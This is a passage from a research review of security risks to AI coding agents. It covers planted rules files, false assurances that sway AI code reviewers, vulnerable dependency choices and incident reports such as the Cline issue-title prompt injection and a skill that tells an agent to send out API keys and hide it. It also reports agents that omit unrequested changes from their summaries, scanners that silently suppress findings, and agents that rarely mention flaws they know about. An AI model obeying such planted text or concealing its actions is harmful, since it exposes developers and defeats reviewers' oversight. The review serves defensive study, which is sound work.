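The effect was much larger in existing C and C++ projects. The researchers removed part of a function where programmers had once made a memory error, and asked the agent to fill it in. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. Five models attempted 20 pairs of tasks, five times each. On average, their rate of secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was widest for GPT-5.6 Sol,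 whose rate fell from 91% to 42%.

The 35-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, because the C and C++ experiment had no neutral version. The researchers also chose tasks where the project had a close parallel to copy. Many coding tasks have none, so the average effect in everyday work is probably smaller. The security check tested for one known flaw in each task, so an answer that passed could still contain others.

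An ordinary request to follow the project's style made the copying worse, widening the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web experiment, agents also benefited less from secure examples when warned about existing code than when told to follow the project's style. They seem to have relied less on the surrounding code in general instead of picking out its flaws.

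The agents often knew enough to avoid the mistake. When asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, three of the models found the relevant flaw in about 70% of cases. But the agents rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This resembles the install-then-flag problem, except that here most agents didn't flag the problem even afterward.

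### Deliberately planted conventions

Sun and colleagues studied accidental flaws. They point out that the same mechanism could be exploited deliberately, but they didn't test whether an attacker could get insecure code into a project or whether agents would treat suspicious code differently.

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested a deliberate attack on agents. They wrote moderate and forceful versions of CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two other models, then completed 36 tasks in C and C++ projects, once with each version and once without any file.

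The files had no clear effect. The six changes in the share of secure answers ranged from -8 to +6 percentage points, and four were improvements. In 30 pairs of answers to the same task, only one of the two answers was secure. The secure answer was the one written with the file in 15 of those pairs, about what chance would produce. But with only one run per task and condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

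Surprisingly, an explicit false rule had less effect than bad example code alone. One possible reason is that example code gives the agent a specific pattern to copy, while any checks already in the surrounding code worked against the rule. The studies also used different models and tasks, and Sun and colleagues ran each task five times. An experiment that planted a rule, insecure code or both in the same projects could separate these explanations.

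Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one message that a reviewer could act on, it said that it had followed the project's CLAUDE.md in adding no extra checks, and it warned that malformed input could still cause an error. The two OpenCode models mentioned the file almost only in their reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions, a model called the file an attack in its reasoning, but this didn't reliably improve security. Compared with the run without the file, security was worse in three of those sessions and better in two.

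Reported effects are much larger in experiments on models running outside a full agent. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put insecure instructions in code comments and asked ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to complete the code. Between 77% and 92% of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary coding tasks. The ordinary tasks used different code and may have offered fewer chances to make these mistakes, so the comments didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. Because the comments were instructions, the experiment tests prompt injection more than belief in a false claim.

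Other researchers have planted examples in collections of code that a model searches before answering. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that when a single vulnerable example was planted, about 48% of the code that CodeLlama, an older model, produced with one search method was vulnerable. That figure includes any code that would have been vulnerable without the planted example. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) found that one planted item per targeted request could lead to vulnerable code, even though the planted items made up less than 0.7% of the collection. In both studies, the planted example was aimed at a particular request, so the attack is harder for someone who can't predict what developers will ask for.

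Evidence about coding agents themselves is therefore thin. Good evidence shows that they copy insecure code when a close example is available, but the only direct test of a planted security convention was too small to show whether such conventions work. The strongest results for deliberate planting come from small or old models that completed code without an agent's tools.

### Does editing the files already require harmful access?

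Security researchers have told the companies that make coding agents about the risk from standing guidance, and the companies have sometimes replied that it isn't their problem. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes how Pillar Security, a software security company, hid instructions in a rules file using invisible characters. In the Cursor demonstration, the developer asked for a simple web page, and the assistant added a script from an outside site without mentioning it.

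Cursor decided that users were responsible for the risk and kept to that view after seeing more details. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions, but on May 1, 2025 it began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text. The warning makes review more realistic by alerting users to text they can't see, but it doesn't help with a false rule written in visible text.

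NVIDIA reported its AGENTS.md test to OpenAI in July 2025. In the test, the malicious dependency wrote an AGENTS.md file that led Codex to make an unrequested change to the program and leave it out of the summary for reviewers. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called that "a fair assessment", because a malicious dependency can already run code, but argued that redirecting the agent adds a new dimension to the attack.

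OpenAI's argument is strong for that case, because someone whose code already runs inside a project can usually steal data or change files without the agent's help. But the agent can still extend the attack. NVIDIA's test ran in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access off, which limits what a dependency can do directly. The agent's changes leave that environment as a pull request, which a developer may merge under their own name. Removing the malicious package later wouldn't remove those changes.

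The argument is much weaker for rules and skills that developers get from strangers. The author of a shared template neither has nor needs access to the projects that copy it. The same is true of anyone who publishes a skill, or who proposes a change to AGENTS.md that a maintainer accepts after a quick look. These people could also offer malicious code, but developers know that code can be dangerous and may be less suspicious of a page of coding advice.

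Companies have dismissed some such reports, but when Qu and colleagues reported problems in four products, the companies confirmed all four and fixed two. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions, with no permission prompt specifically for that. Codex's sandbox worked as designed, but the agent could still write package manager settings that pointed to an attacker's registry, because a project may legitimately contain settings files. These settings stay in the project after the session ends and can redirect a later install unrelated to the skill.

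## Experiments with false assurances that code is secure

Coding agents also judge code, for example when they review a proposed change or check their own work. Text around the code may falsely claim that an expert wrote it or that somebody has already checked it. Some attackers already try to mislead automated judges. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection systems.

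### Identical code with different context

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether short pieces of code were vulnerable. The C and C++ set had 435 vulnerable functions and a harmless counterpart for each. The 970 Python and 1,242 Java samples were all vulnerable.

The researchers kept the code the same and varied three kinds of context, each in a reassuring and an alarming version. They attributed the code to a security expert or a new junior developer, reported that an automated analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable, and framed the task around recognizing safe code or around missing a vulnerability. They also tested a second wording of each.

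Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags. The recall gap is recall with the alarming context minus recall with the reassuring one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 318 of the 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions (73.1%) with no added context. It flagged 266 (61.1%) when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, and 388 (89.2%) when told the opposite. Its recall gap is therefore about 28 percentage points, which is a relative gap of 38% when divided by the 73.1% baseline.

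The relative gap, averaged over models, languages and wordings, was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These averages ignore direction, so a model that became more suspicious after a reassurance also counts as susceptible.

Task framing has the largest effect but is the least like a false assurance, because the person running the review usually writes the task. For one of the two framings, Shahriar and colleagues also compared confirming that code follows guidelines with looking for violations, which they acknowledge are different tasks.

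The recall gap also overstates what an attacker gains from reassurance, because part of the gap comes from the alarming version. The table separates the two effects for the explicit earlier verdict, showing the share of C and C++ functions that each model flagged.

| Model | Vulnerable, no context | Vulnerable, told "safe" | Vulnerable, told "vulnerable" | Harmless, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
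| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 81.7% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% | 28.3% | 69.2% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 20.3% | 45.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3% | 20.9% | 48.6% | 38.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 85.0% | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.1% | 90.3% | 81.1% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 61.1% | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 80.0% |

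A false "safe" verdict lowered recall by about 9.5 points on average. Llama 3.3 lost 24 points, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral lost none. A vaguer statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks generally had a smaller effect. In five of the models, it shifted recall by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 11.1 for the "safe" verdict.

Naming a security expert as the author lowered recall by 7 to 18 points in four of the five open models. Claude's recall rose by about 10 points when it was told that an expert had written the code and by about 9 when it was told that a junior developer had, so it may have been reacting to any mention of an author. Reputation biases human reviewers too. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the author's displayed job title. By the paper's rough estimate, this bias could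 explain a third of the gap in how much resistance junior and senior engineers' code meets at Google.

### More warnings without better detection

Context that made a model flag more vulnerable functions also made it flag more harmless ones. Claude flagged 223 of the 435 harmless functions when told the code was safe and 364 when told it was vulnerable. It classified 55% of all 870 functions correctly in the first case and 53% in the second. Across all the models and contexts, each extra percentage point of recall came with about one extra percentage point in the false alarm rate.

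The models' explanations were often wrong as well. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a security expert had written them. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and gave a clearly wrong reason for the other five.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how readily a model flags code without improving its ability to find flaws. Their data fit this conclusion, but the test was unlikely to produce any other result. Before receiving any context, most of the models flagged harmless functions nearly as often as vulnerable ones (see the last column of the table). If a model can hardly tell the two groups apart, anything that makes it flag more of one will make it flag more of the other.

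The experiment is therefore good evidence that context sways a model that is close to guessing, but weaker evidence that a false assurance can make a model miss a flaw it would otherwise detect easily. The results for different types of flaw also suggest this distinction. An earlier verdict shifted recall by an average of 16.8 points for flaws that require following the program's logic, but 10.5 points for those with a recognizable pattern.

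### False comments next to recognizable flaws

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested a similar reassurance and found almost no effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and added comments that falsely described the code as reviewed and approved. Without comments, five commercial models caught 89% to 96% of the flaws and three open models caught 53% to 72%. With the false comments, detection rates changed by -4 to +5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

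Thornton nevertheless attributes 28 misses to the comments. Fourteen of them occurred with the standard review prompt, where the five commercial models missed flaws that they had caught in the bare code. But the same models also caught 13 flaws in the code with false comments that they had missed in the bare code. Each test ran only once, so most of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. One program may be an exception, because three models missed its flaw with the same comment.

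The test contained no harmless programs, so a model that suspected every program could have scored well if each answer included one of the expected keywords for the flaw.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that somebody had already checked the code barely affected them. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, the explicit "safe" verdict changed the two models' recall by less than five points in every language.

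The results do conflict for Llama 3.3. The "safe" verdict lowered its recall by 24 points in C and C++ and by about 10 in Java and Python, whereas Thornton's comments lowered it by one point. The flaws in Thornton's code were probably easier to recognize. Shahriar and colleagues also put the false claim in the user's own request, which there is some reason to trust, while Thornton put it in the code under review.

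A planted claim would usually be in the material under review, as in Thornton's test, but real flaws are often as hard to spot as those in the other study. Neither experiment combined a claim in the reviewed material with flaws that hard to spot. Shahriar and colleagues cite Thornton as evidence that recent models resist false comments, and their own results don't contradict that.

### Warnings and other defenses

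Shahriar and colleagues also simulated a review tool that reads the author's name, the description and the commit message along with the code. When this material contained false reassurance of all three kinds, the models cleared between 16% and 97% of the vulnerable functions they had caught when shown the code alone. These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the comparison was not with honest text and some verdicts would have changed on a second run anyway.

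A detailed instruction to distrust everything around the code helped some models much more than others. The share of cleared functions fell from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini, but only from 93% to 88% for Llama 4. It rose from 16% to 25% for Claude. Thornton had better results from a similar warning about comments, which reduced the 14 misses to four, though run-to-run variation makes that comparison uncertain too. A warning in the prompt therefore needs testing on the model that will receive it.

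*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) tested a prompt that has the model state relevant best practices and adds reasoning cues before the model answers. This reduced sensitivity to biased wording by about half, but the study covered software-engineering decisions in general rather than security in particular.

Thornton's most effective defense was to give the model the findings of a static analyzer, a program that checks code for known flaws without running it. This raised detection to 96.9%. But Thornton had first confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the test, so the result doesn't show what happens when the analyzer misses one, and it doesn't measure false alarms. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, telling Claude that an automated analysis had found a problem raised its false-alarm rate from 63% to 84%,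 so a mistaken finding from an analyzer could also mislead a reviewer.

Thornton advises against removing untrusted comments, mainly because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. Elsewhere, Thornton treats that same four-point difference as statistically insignificant. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test removing descriptions, which they point out can help a reviewer understand what a change is for. They suggest hiding the description while the model assesses security, then showing it when the model checks whether the code does what the author intended.

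### Claims in pull-request descriptions

A reviewer with tools can check some claims about a code change. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) gave eight models access to a project's files and history and asked them to approve or reject proposed changes. Each change undid a real security fix and came with one of 15 misleading descriptions. The review prompt didn't mention security.

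Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most of the harmful changes whatever the description said. The weaker models' decisions depended much more on whether they could check the author's claims. They often noticed when a description mentioned tests that the change didn't contain. When the justification lay outside the project, such as approval in an earlier discussion, some of them rejected fewer than 35% of the changes.

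Even GLM-5 approved some changes when the description cited an earlier approval, though it rejected more than 80% of those same changes under other descriptions. Melo and colleagues also cite Mitropoulos and colleagues, who found that describing a change as safe can make models less likely to notice a vulnerability.

The benchmark has no neutral description as a baseline, so it is better for comparing descriptions than for measuring the effect of a false one. It also has no harmless changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The researchers kept only changes that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had approved in a first round, which makes those two models look worse than they would on an unfiltered set.

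The models that did well seem to have done so in different ways. GPT-5.5 used its tools more than the others to investigate the project. Opus 4.7 described the submission as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. Melo and colleagues recommend that a reviewer list the claims in a description, then test each one against the code, the tests or an independent source. This would help most with claims that a removed check is redundant. Some models repeated such claims in their approvals without looking for the check that supposedly made the removed one redundant.

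### False claims and agents that write code

An accurate security rule can improve the code a model writes. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found that naming the relevant weaknesses in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct and secure code from 56.1% to 68.6%. The prompt named exactly the weaknesses the tests checked, so a general list of rules would probably help less.

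The false project rules that Santos de Moura and colleagues planted had no clear effect, while Munir and colleagues' comments instructing models to write insecure code seemed to have a very large one. Thornton argues that comments influence models more during code writing than during code review. That may be right, but Thornton tested assurances about existing code rather than instructions, so the type of text could also explain the difference.

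*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that agents sometimes explicitly recognized a risk and still wrote the insecure code. It recommends that an unresolved risk block the work instead of only producing a warning.

The most extensive test of false claims on working agents used accusations rather than assurances. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents start from correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a problem. Some of the 365 tasks invited the agent to weaken a security setting. Among 14 models tested in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1%. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

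In most of Opus 5's damaging runs, the agent had already cited evidence that the work was correct. False claims in project files such as AGENTS.md were especially effective. Across the models, agents accepted the claim and made the harmful change in 39.7% of the runs that used such files.

Mao and colleagues then required agents to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four harnesses, this rule cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% when the harness blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed. All the accusations were false, so the study can't show whether these defenses would also make agents ignore accurate bug reports.

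### Single verdicts and agents with tools

Shahriar and colleagues asked models for one immediate verdict on an isolated piece of code, with an explanation of at most ten words. A coding agent can open the rest of the project, run its tests and use a static analyzer. The experiment therefore shows how a false assurance affects a model's first impression. That impression may influence whether an agent investigates at all, but the results can't predict the agent's final decision.

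Tools help only if the agent uses them and they cover the flaw. A passing test suite is little evidence that code can withstand an attack nobody wrote a test for. When Munir and colleagues screened the vulnerable code their models had produced, the best single detector missed about a third of it, and conventional static analyzers missed considerably more.

Text in a project can also affect security scanners. Many static analyzers let developers silence a warning with a comment. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) found AI-based scanners that hid findings in response to such comments and did not report doing so. A reviewer who receives a clean report therefore needs to know what the scanner skipped or suppressed.

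Neither of the experiments with tools measured how often an agent, given a false assurance that a test could disprove, runs that test before accepting the assurance. Melo and colleagues' reviewers could search the project but not run it. Their software also supports reviewers inside Claude Code with a full command line, but the paper gives no results for that setup. Mao and colleagues' agents could run commands, but the experiment deliberately denied them access to the facts that would have settled each accusation.

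## Data on the dependencies agents choose in real repositories

Coding agents also choose vulnerable packages when nobody is known to be deceiving them. How often this happens matters for planted claims, because one false version number is easy to miss in a project that already has several bad ones. Public pull requests on GitHub give a rough idea of the rate.

### Known-vulnerable versions in pull requests

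*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), an early version of *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in seven package ecosystems, including npm, PyPI and Maven. For each package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability published before the date of the pull request. Whoever made the change could therefore have known about every vulnerability counted.

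| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| The same, per 10,000 additions and updates | 246 | 164 |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed by an update or removal | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect on vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

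Agents chose a known-vulnerable version 82 more times per 10,000 additions and updates. The remaining 39,000 or so changes were removals, which involve no choice of version.

Agents and people introduced critical vulnerabilities at about the same rate, with about 77 per 10,000 additions and updates for agents (290 in total) and 76 for people (305 in total). The extra vulnerabilities from agents had lower severity ratings. For example, agents introduced about 167 vulnerabilities rated high per 10,000 additions and updates, compared with 71 for people.

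However, agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix. A fixed version existed for more than 80% of the vulnerable choices in both groups, but agents' choices required upgrading to a new major version almost three times as often, which can break a program that relies on the old version's behavior. Agents may have been recalling versions from an older major series, though the study didn't test this.

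The net effect looks worse for agents than for people, mainly because people fixed more than twice as many vulnerable dependencies. But the counts include proposed changes that maintainers never merged, so agents didn't necessarily leave 98 more vulnerable dependencies in the projects.

### Problems with the human comparison

The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They identified agents by the traces they leave, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/", Devin's bot account, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. For comparison, they sampled other pull requests from the same popular repositories. If an agent or bot left none of the traces they searched for, its work could end up in the human sample.

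Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests because bots or AI agents had created them. Singla and colleagues used all 6,618. If some of those bots were programs like Dependabot, which mainly replace outdated and vulnerable dependency versions, they could have made many of the fixes credited to people.

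The two groups also did different work. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, while the agents' averaged fewer than two. A quarter of the human pull requests removed at least 232 lines, while a quarter of the agents' removed at least 65. If someone deletes an old part of a project along with its manifest, every vulnerable entry in that manifest counts as a fix. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may differ, so they present the human figures as context and don't test the difference between the two rates.

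Pooling many projects can reverse a comparison. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that change cloud and server configuration. Maintainers merged 87.4% of those in which a developer had used an agent without disclosing it, compared with 78.9% of those with no trace of an agent. Within the same repositories, though, they merged the undisclosed agent work 4 percentage points less often. The pooled rate was apparently higher because more of the undisclosed agent work came from projects that accept nearly everything.

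Changes in the same project also tend to resemble one another, so thousands of them provide less evidence than the same number of independent changes would. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measured how soon developers modified merged code in AIDev. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across repositories and treated every line as independent, developers seemed to modify code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 of the 22 still showed this after the researchers accounted for similarity within repositories. Nobody seems to have made this correction for the dependency data.

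The 2.46% figure is therefore a usable estimate of how often agents proposed vulnerable versions in these projects, but the gap between agents and people is weak evidence that agents choose worse versions. Comparing agents and people within the same repository, with the bots removed, would be a much better test.

### Older data and newer agents

The estimate is also getting old. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives August 1, 2025 as the dataset's cutoff. Claude Code, which is used in many of the experiments with planted text, made only 2.7% of the agents' dependency changes. Copilot, Devin and Codex made most of the rest.

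Newer agents may do better, especially with npm, which accounts for 71.8% of all the changes. In the controlled test by Sharma and colleagues, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declared an outdated version in any of the 17 npm or 44 PyPI runs that added the expected package. Most of the outdated versions were for GitHub Actions and Maven, so an agent's rate of vulnerable choices could vary a lot by ecosystem.

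### How agents add and pin packages

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) also used AIDev, covering 26,760 agent pull requests in four language groups. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to a manifest. Agents gave a version for 75% of the 2,128 new dependencies, ranging from 47% in C# to 100% in TypeScript and Go.

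These counts are hard to reconcile with those of Singla and colleagues, whose figures imply that agents added dependencies about 24,000 times in largely the same pull requests. Twist and Zhang found only 95 new dependencies for TypeScript and JavaScript, the languages that use npm. Their narrower choice of languages can't explain a gap this large, so the two teams' programs for reading manifests probably counted different things. Until someone explains the gap, relying on the finding that agents rarely add dependencies would be unwise.

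Twist and Zhang treat specifying a version as good practice, and it does make a build more predictable. They didn't check whether the versions agents chose were current or safe. An exact version protects a project from a malicious release published later, but it also keeps any known vulnerability in place until someone changes the version.

Agents' changes to build files also had mixed effects on quality. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 945 build files that agents had changed, and found new quality problems in 66 and existing problems removed in 31. Of the 364 new problems, 97 involved wildcards. A wildcard in a version field has the opposite weakness to an exact version, because it lets the package manager accept a release that nobody on the project has seen.

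Agents also use a wider range of libraries in real projects than models do in isolated exercises. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of tasks, while the agents in Twist and Zhang's data imported 3,988. Well-known libraries were still the most used, including React for web pages and pytest for testing Python code.

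Twist and Zhang suggest that seeing a whole project encourages agents to use more varied libraries. A simpler explanation is that the 1,832 repositories already use many different libraries. An agent that imports React in a React project is following the project, so the import is weak evidence of the agent's own preferences. If existing files determine most library choices, an attacker who can edit those files has more influence than the exercises suggest.

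### How often reviewers step in

In Twist and Zhang's study, maintainers merged 57.4% of the agent pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 72.5% of all agent pull requests. The mix of languages explains part of the gap, but pull requests that added a dependency still had a merge rate about 11 points lower in both Python and C#, where agents added most of the dependencies. Pull requests that add a dependency may also be larger or more ambitious, so reviewers weren't necessarily objecting to the package.

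Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agent pull requests in AIDev received no review, and that only AI tools had commented on most of the rest. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests. Some maintainers may read a change and merge it without commenting, and those pull requests would count as unreviewed.

This low figure seems to have more to do with the projects than with how people treat agents. In repositories that also had pull requests in the human sample, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on the human ones.

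*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of merged agent pull requests needed explicit help from a reviewer, through feedback or a direct change to the code. Among rejected ones, 33.1% contained no visible reason for the decision. These figures suggest that a planted dependency could often reach a project without discussion, though neither measures how often reviewers changed a package name or version.

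### Risky patterns in public projects

Many projects already contain the kinds of entries an attacker would plant. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for several of them in June 2026.

| Pattern | Approximate count |
|---|---|
| README files that add a registry with pip's extra-registry option | 5,500 |
| Python requirements files that use the same option | 6,900 |
| Requirements files that contain the address of PyTorch's own registry | 10,000 |
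| Repositories that pin a recent vulnerable release, Python (20 packages) | 155,000 |
| The same, npm (20 packages) | 519,000 |
| The same, Cargo (5 packages) | 11,000 |
| Requirements files with one particular misspelling of tqdm, a progress-bar library | 960 |

Bagmar and Saraf warn that these totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The totals for vulnerable releases add up separate searches, so a repository that pins vulnerable releases of three packages may be counted three times. But the searches covered only the three most recent vulnerable releases of each package, which lowers the totals. Many of the repositories are probably abandoned, and the search doesn't show which ones people still install from.

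Published skills have the same problem. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 1,555 public skills, 3.2% of those it examined, that depend on a dependency version with a known vulnerability. In 78% of these, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author released the skill. The share is 57% when counting only versions the author had pinned. Authors often updated their skills afterward but rarely removed the vulnerable dependency. An agent could therefore get a vulnerable version from trusted guidance without an attacker's involvement.

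Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 dependency additions and updates, choosing known-vulnerable versions at the rate Singla and colleagues found, and an attacker plants one more. A scanner that catches every known-vulnerable version would raise 247 alerts, only one of them from the attack. The company could protect itself by fixing all 247, but it couldn't tell from the alerts alone that someone had targeted it.

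Extra registries are harder to handle because many projects need them and a company can't remove them all. Bagmar and Saraf add that project READMEs often don't mention these registries, so a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar address in a requirements file may find nothing in the documentation to check it against.

The file also doesn't show why someone chose an entry. An old version may be a mistake, the result of a planted claim, or a sensible choice that keeps other parts of the program working. Sharma and colleagues saw both of their agents choose older releases for compatibility. The 2.46% could in principle include planted versions, since nobody investigated where the 924 choices came from.

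### Installs that never reach a commit

A repository records only committed changes. An agent might install a misspelled package, notice the error and correct the manifest before committing. The repository would then show only the corrected manifest, although the wrong package's code may already have run on the developer's machine. An agent that sets up an existing project may commit nothing, so the installs in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, where agents accepted every vulnerable version, would not appear in data like AIDev.

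The detailed AIDev data also cover only popular public repositories, those with more than 100 GitHub stars. They exclude companies' private code, although companies are the main users of private registries and so the main targets of dependency confusion. Even in public projects, Singla and colleagues may have missed packages from an organization's own registry, because public vulnerability databases don't cover them. To measure these choices, researchers would need the harness's logs of which packages an agent installed and where they came from.

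## Incident reports of attacks aimed at coding agents

Companies rarely publish logs of what their agents install, so most evidence of real attacks comes from incident reports. Headlines often conflate three situations: an agent acts on false or hostile text, an attacker tampers with the agent's own software, or a person installs something harmful for an agent to use. Only incidents of the first kind show how easily text misleads agents. The clearest of these that also affected users is the hijack of the Cline project in February 2026.

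### Agents that acted on false text

The best-documented false package name in agents' guidance was added by accident. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to a single commit from October 17, 2025. The commit added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. Two of them contained instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, an npm tool that downloads a package and runs it in one step. The name blends those of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

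By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, 237 GitHub repositories contained it, all traced back to the same commit. About a hundred were forks (copies of the whole repository). One user had put the skills in more than 30 of their own projects, and someone had translated the skills into Japanese. None of the repositories belonged to a major project. The case shows how widely one mistake can spread when people copy guidance without checking it, but not how often models make such mistakes.

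Eriksen's harmless placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five. Eriksen reports that other packages nobody uses get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none, and so attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but a download count doesn't show who ran the command, and a person could have copied it from one of the files. Npx also asks for confirmation before it fetches a new package, and nobody recorded whether an agent or a developer agreed. If an attacker had registered the name first, the downloads suggest that the malware would have reached at most a few machines a day.

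Another npm package, unused-imports, reportedly contained malware, and security writers have cited it as a case of slopsquatting. Models reportedly suggest this name as a short form of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real tool for tidying JavaScript code. People can easily shorten it the same way, so the package isn't good evidence that its author was targeting language models. Churilov's count of registered names has the same ambiguity.

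In the Cline hijack, an attacker deliberately wrote text for an agent. Cline is an open-source coding agent, and in December 2025 its maintainers began using Claude to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The workflow put the issue's title into Claude's prompt and allowed Claude to run commands.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a title written to look like an error message could get the model to install a package from an attacker's repository. Code in that package could then alter stored files that Cline's release process reused, and thereby gain access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan published the finding on February 9, 2026, after trying for weeks to reach the maintainers, and they removed the workflow the same day. But they failed to cancel one of the publishing credentials. On February 17, someone used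 it to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the personal assistant OpenClaw. The release stayed on npm for about eight hours.

Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project, and believes that someone else found the test and used it against Cline. The damage was mild because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but an attacker with the same access could have distributed malware. Bagmar and Saraf's agents ignored a planted error message, but they had a manifest and working code to compare it with. An agent that sorts issues has much less to check a stranger's message against. Cline's agent also had permission to run commands, which it didn't need for a job that was mostly reading and labeling.

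The people who installed the altered release ran an agent whose software an attacker had changed, not one that had been deceived. The incident therefore belongs to two of the three situations, each at a different stage.

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security reported an instruction file written to make Codex install a malicious package. Researchers have tested similar attacks using planted guidance, and the file suggests that attackers have had the same idea. It doesn't show that Codex followed the instructions on anyone's machine.

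Pillar Security reports that Claude Code refused a similar attack during the hackerbot-claw campaign, in which an AI agent targeted popular GitHub repositories. One repository used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the attacker replaced the project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions. Claude Code detected and refused them within 82 seconds. Pillar Security calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened.

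A single refusal can't show how often agents refuse, and openly hostile instructions are easier to recognize than a false project rule about libraries. The case is still useful because incident reports usually leave out such refusals. When an agent ignores a malicious file, the developer may never learn that anything happened.

Google's engineers have found malicious instructions among the files that people upload to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a skill that told an agent to send API keys and configuration files to an outside address. The skill described this as maintenance and told the agent not to mention it, on the grounds that it might confuse the user. No scanner had flagged the file in nearly two months.

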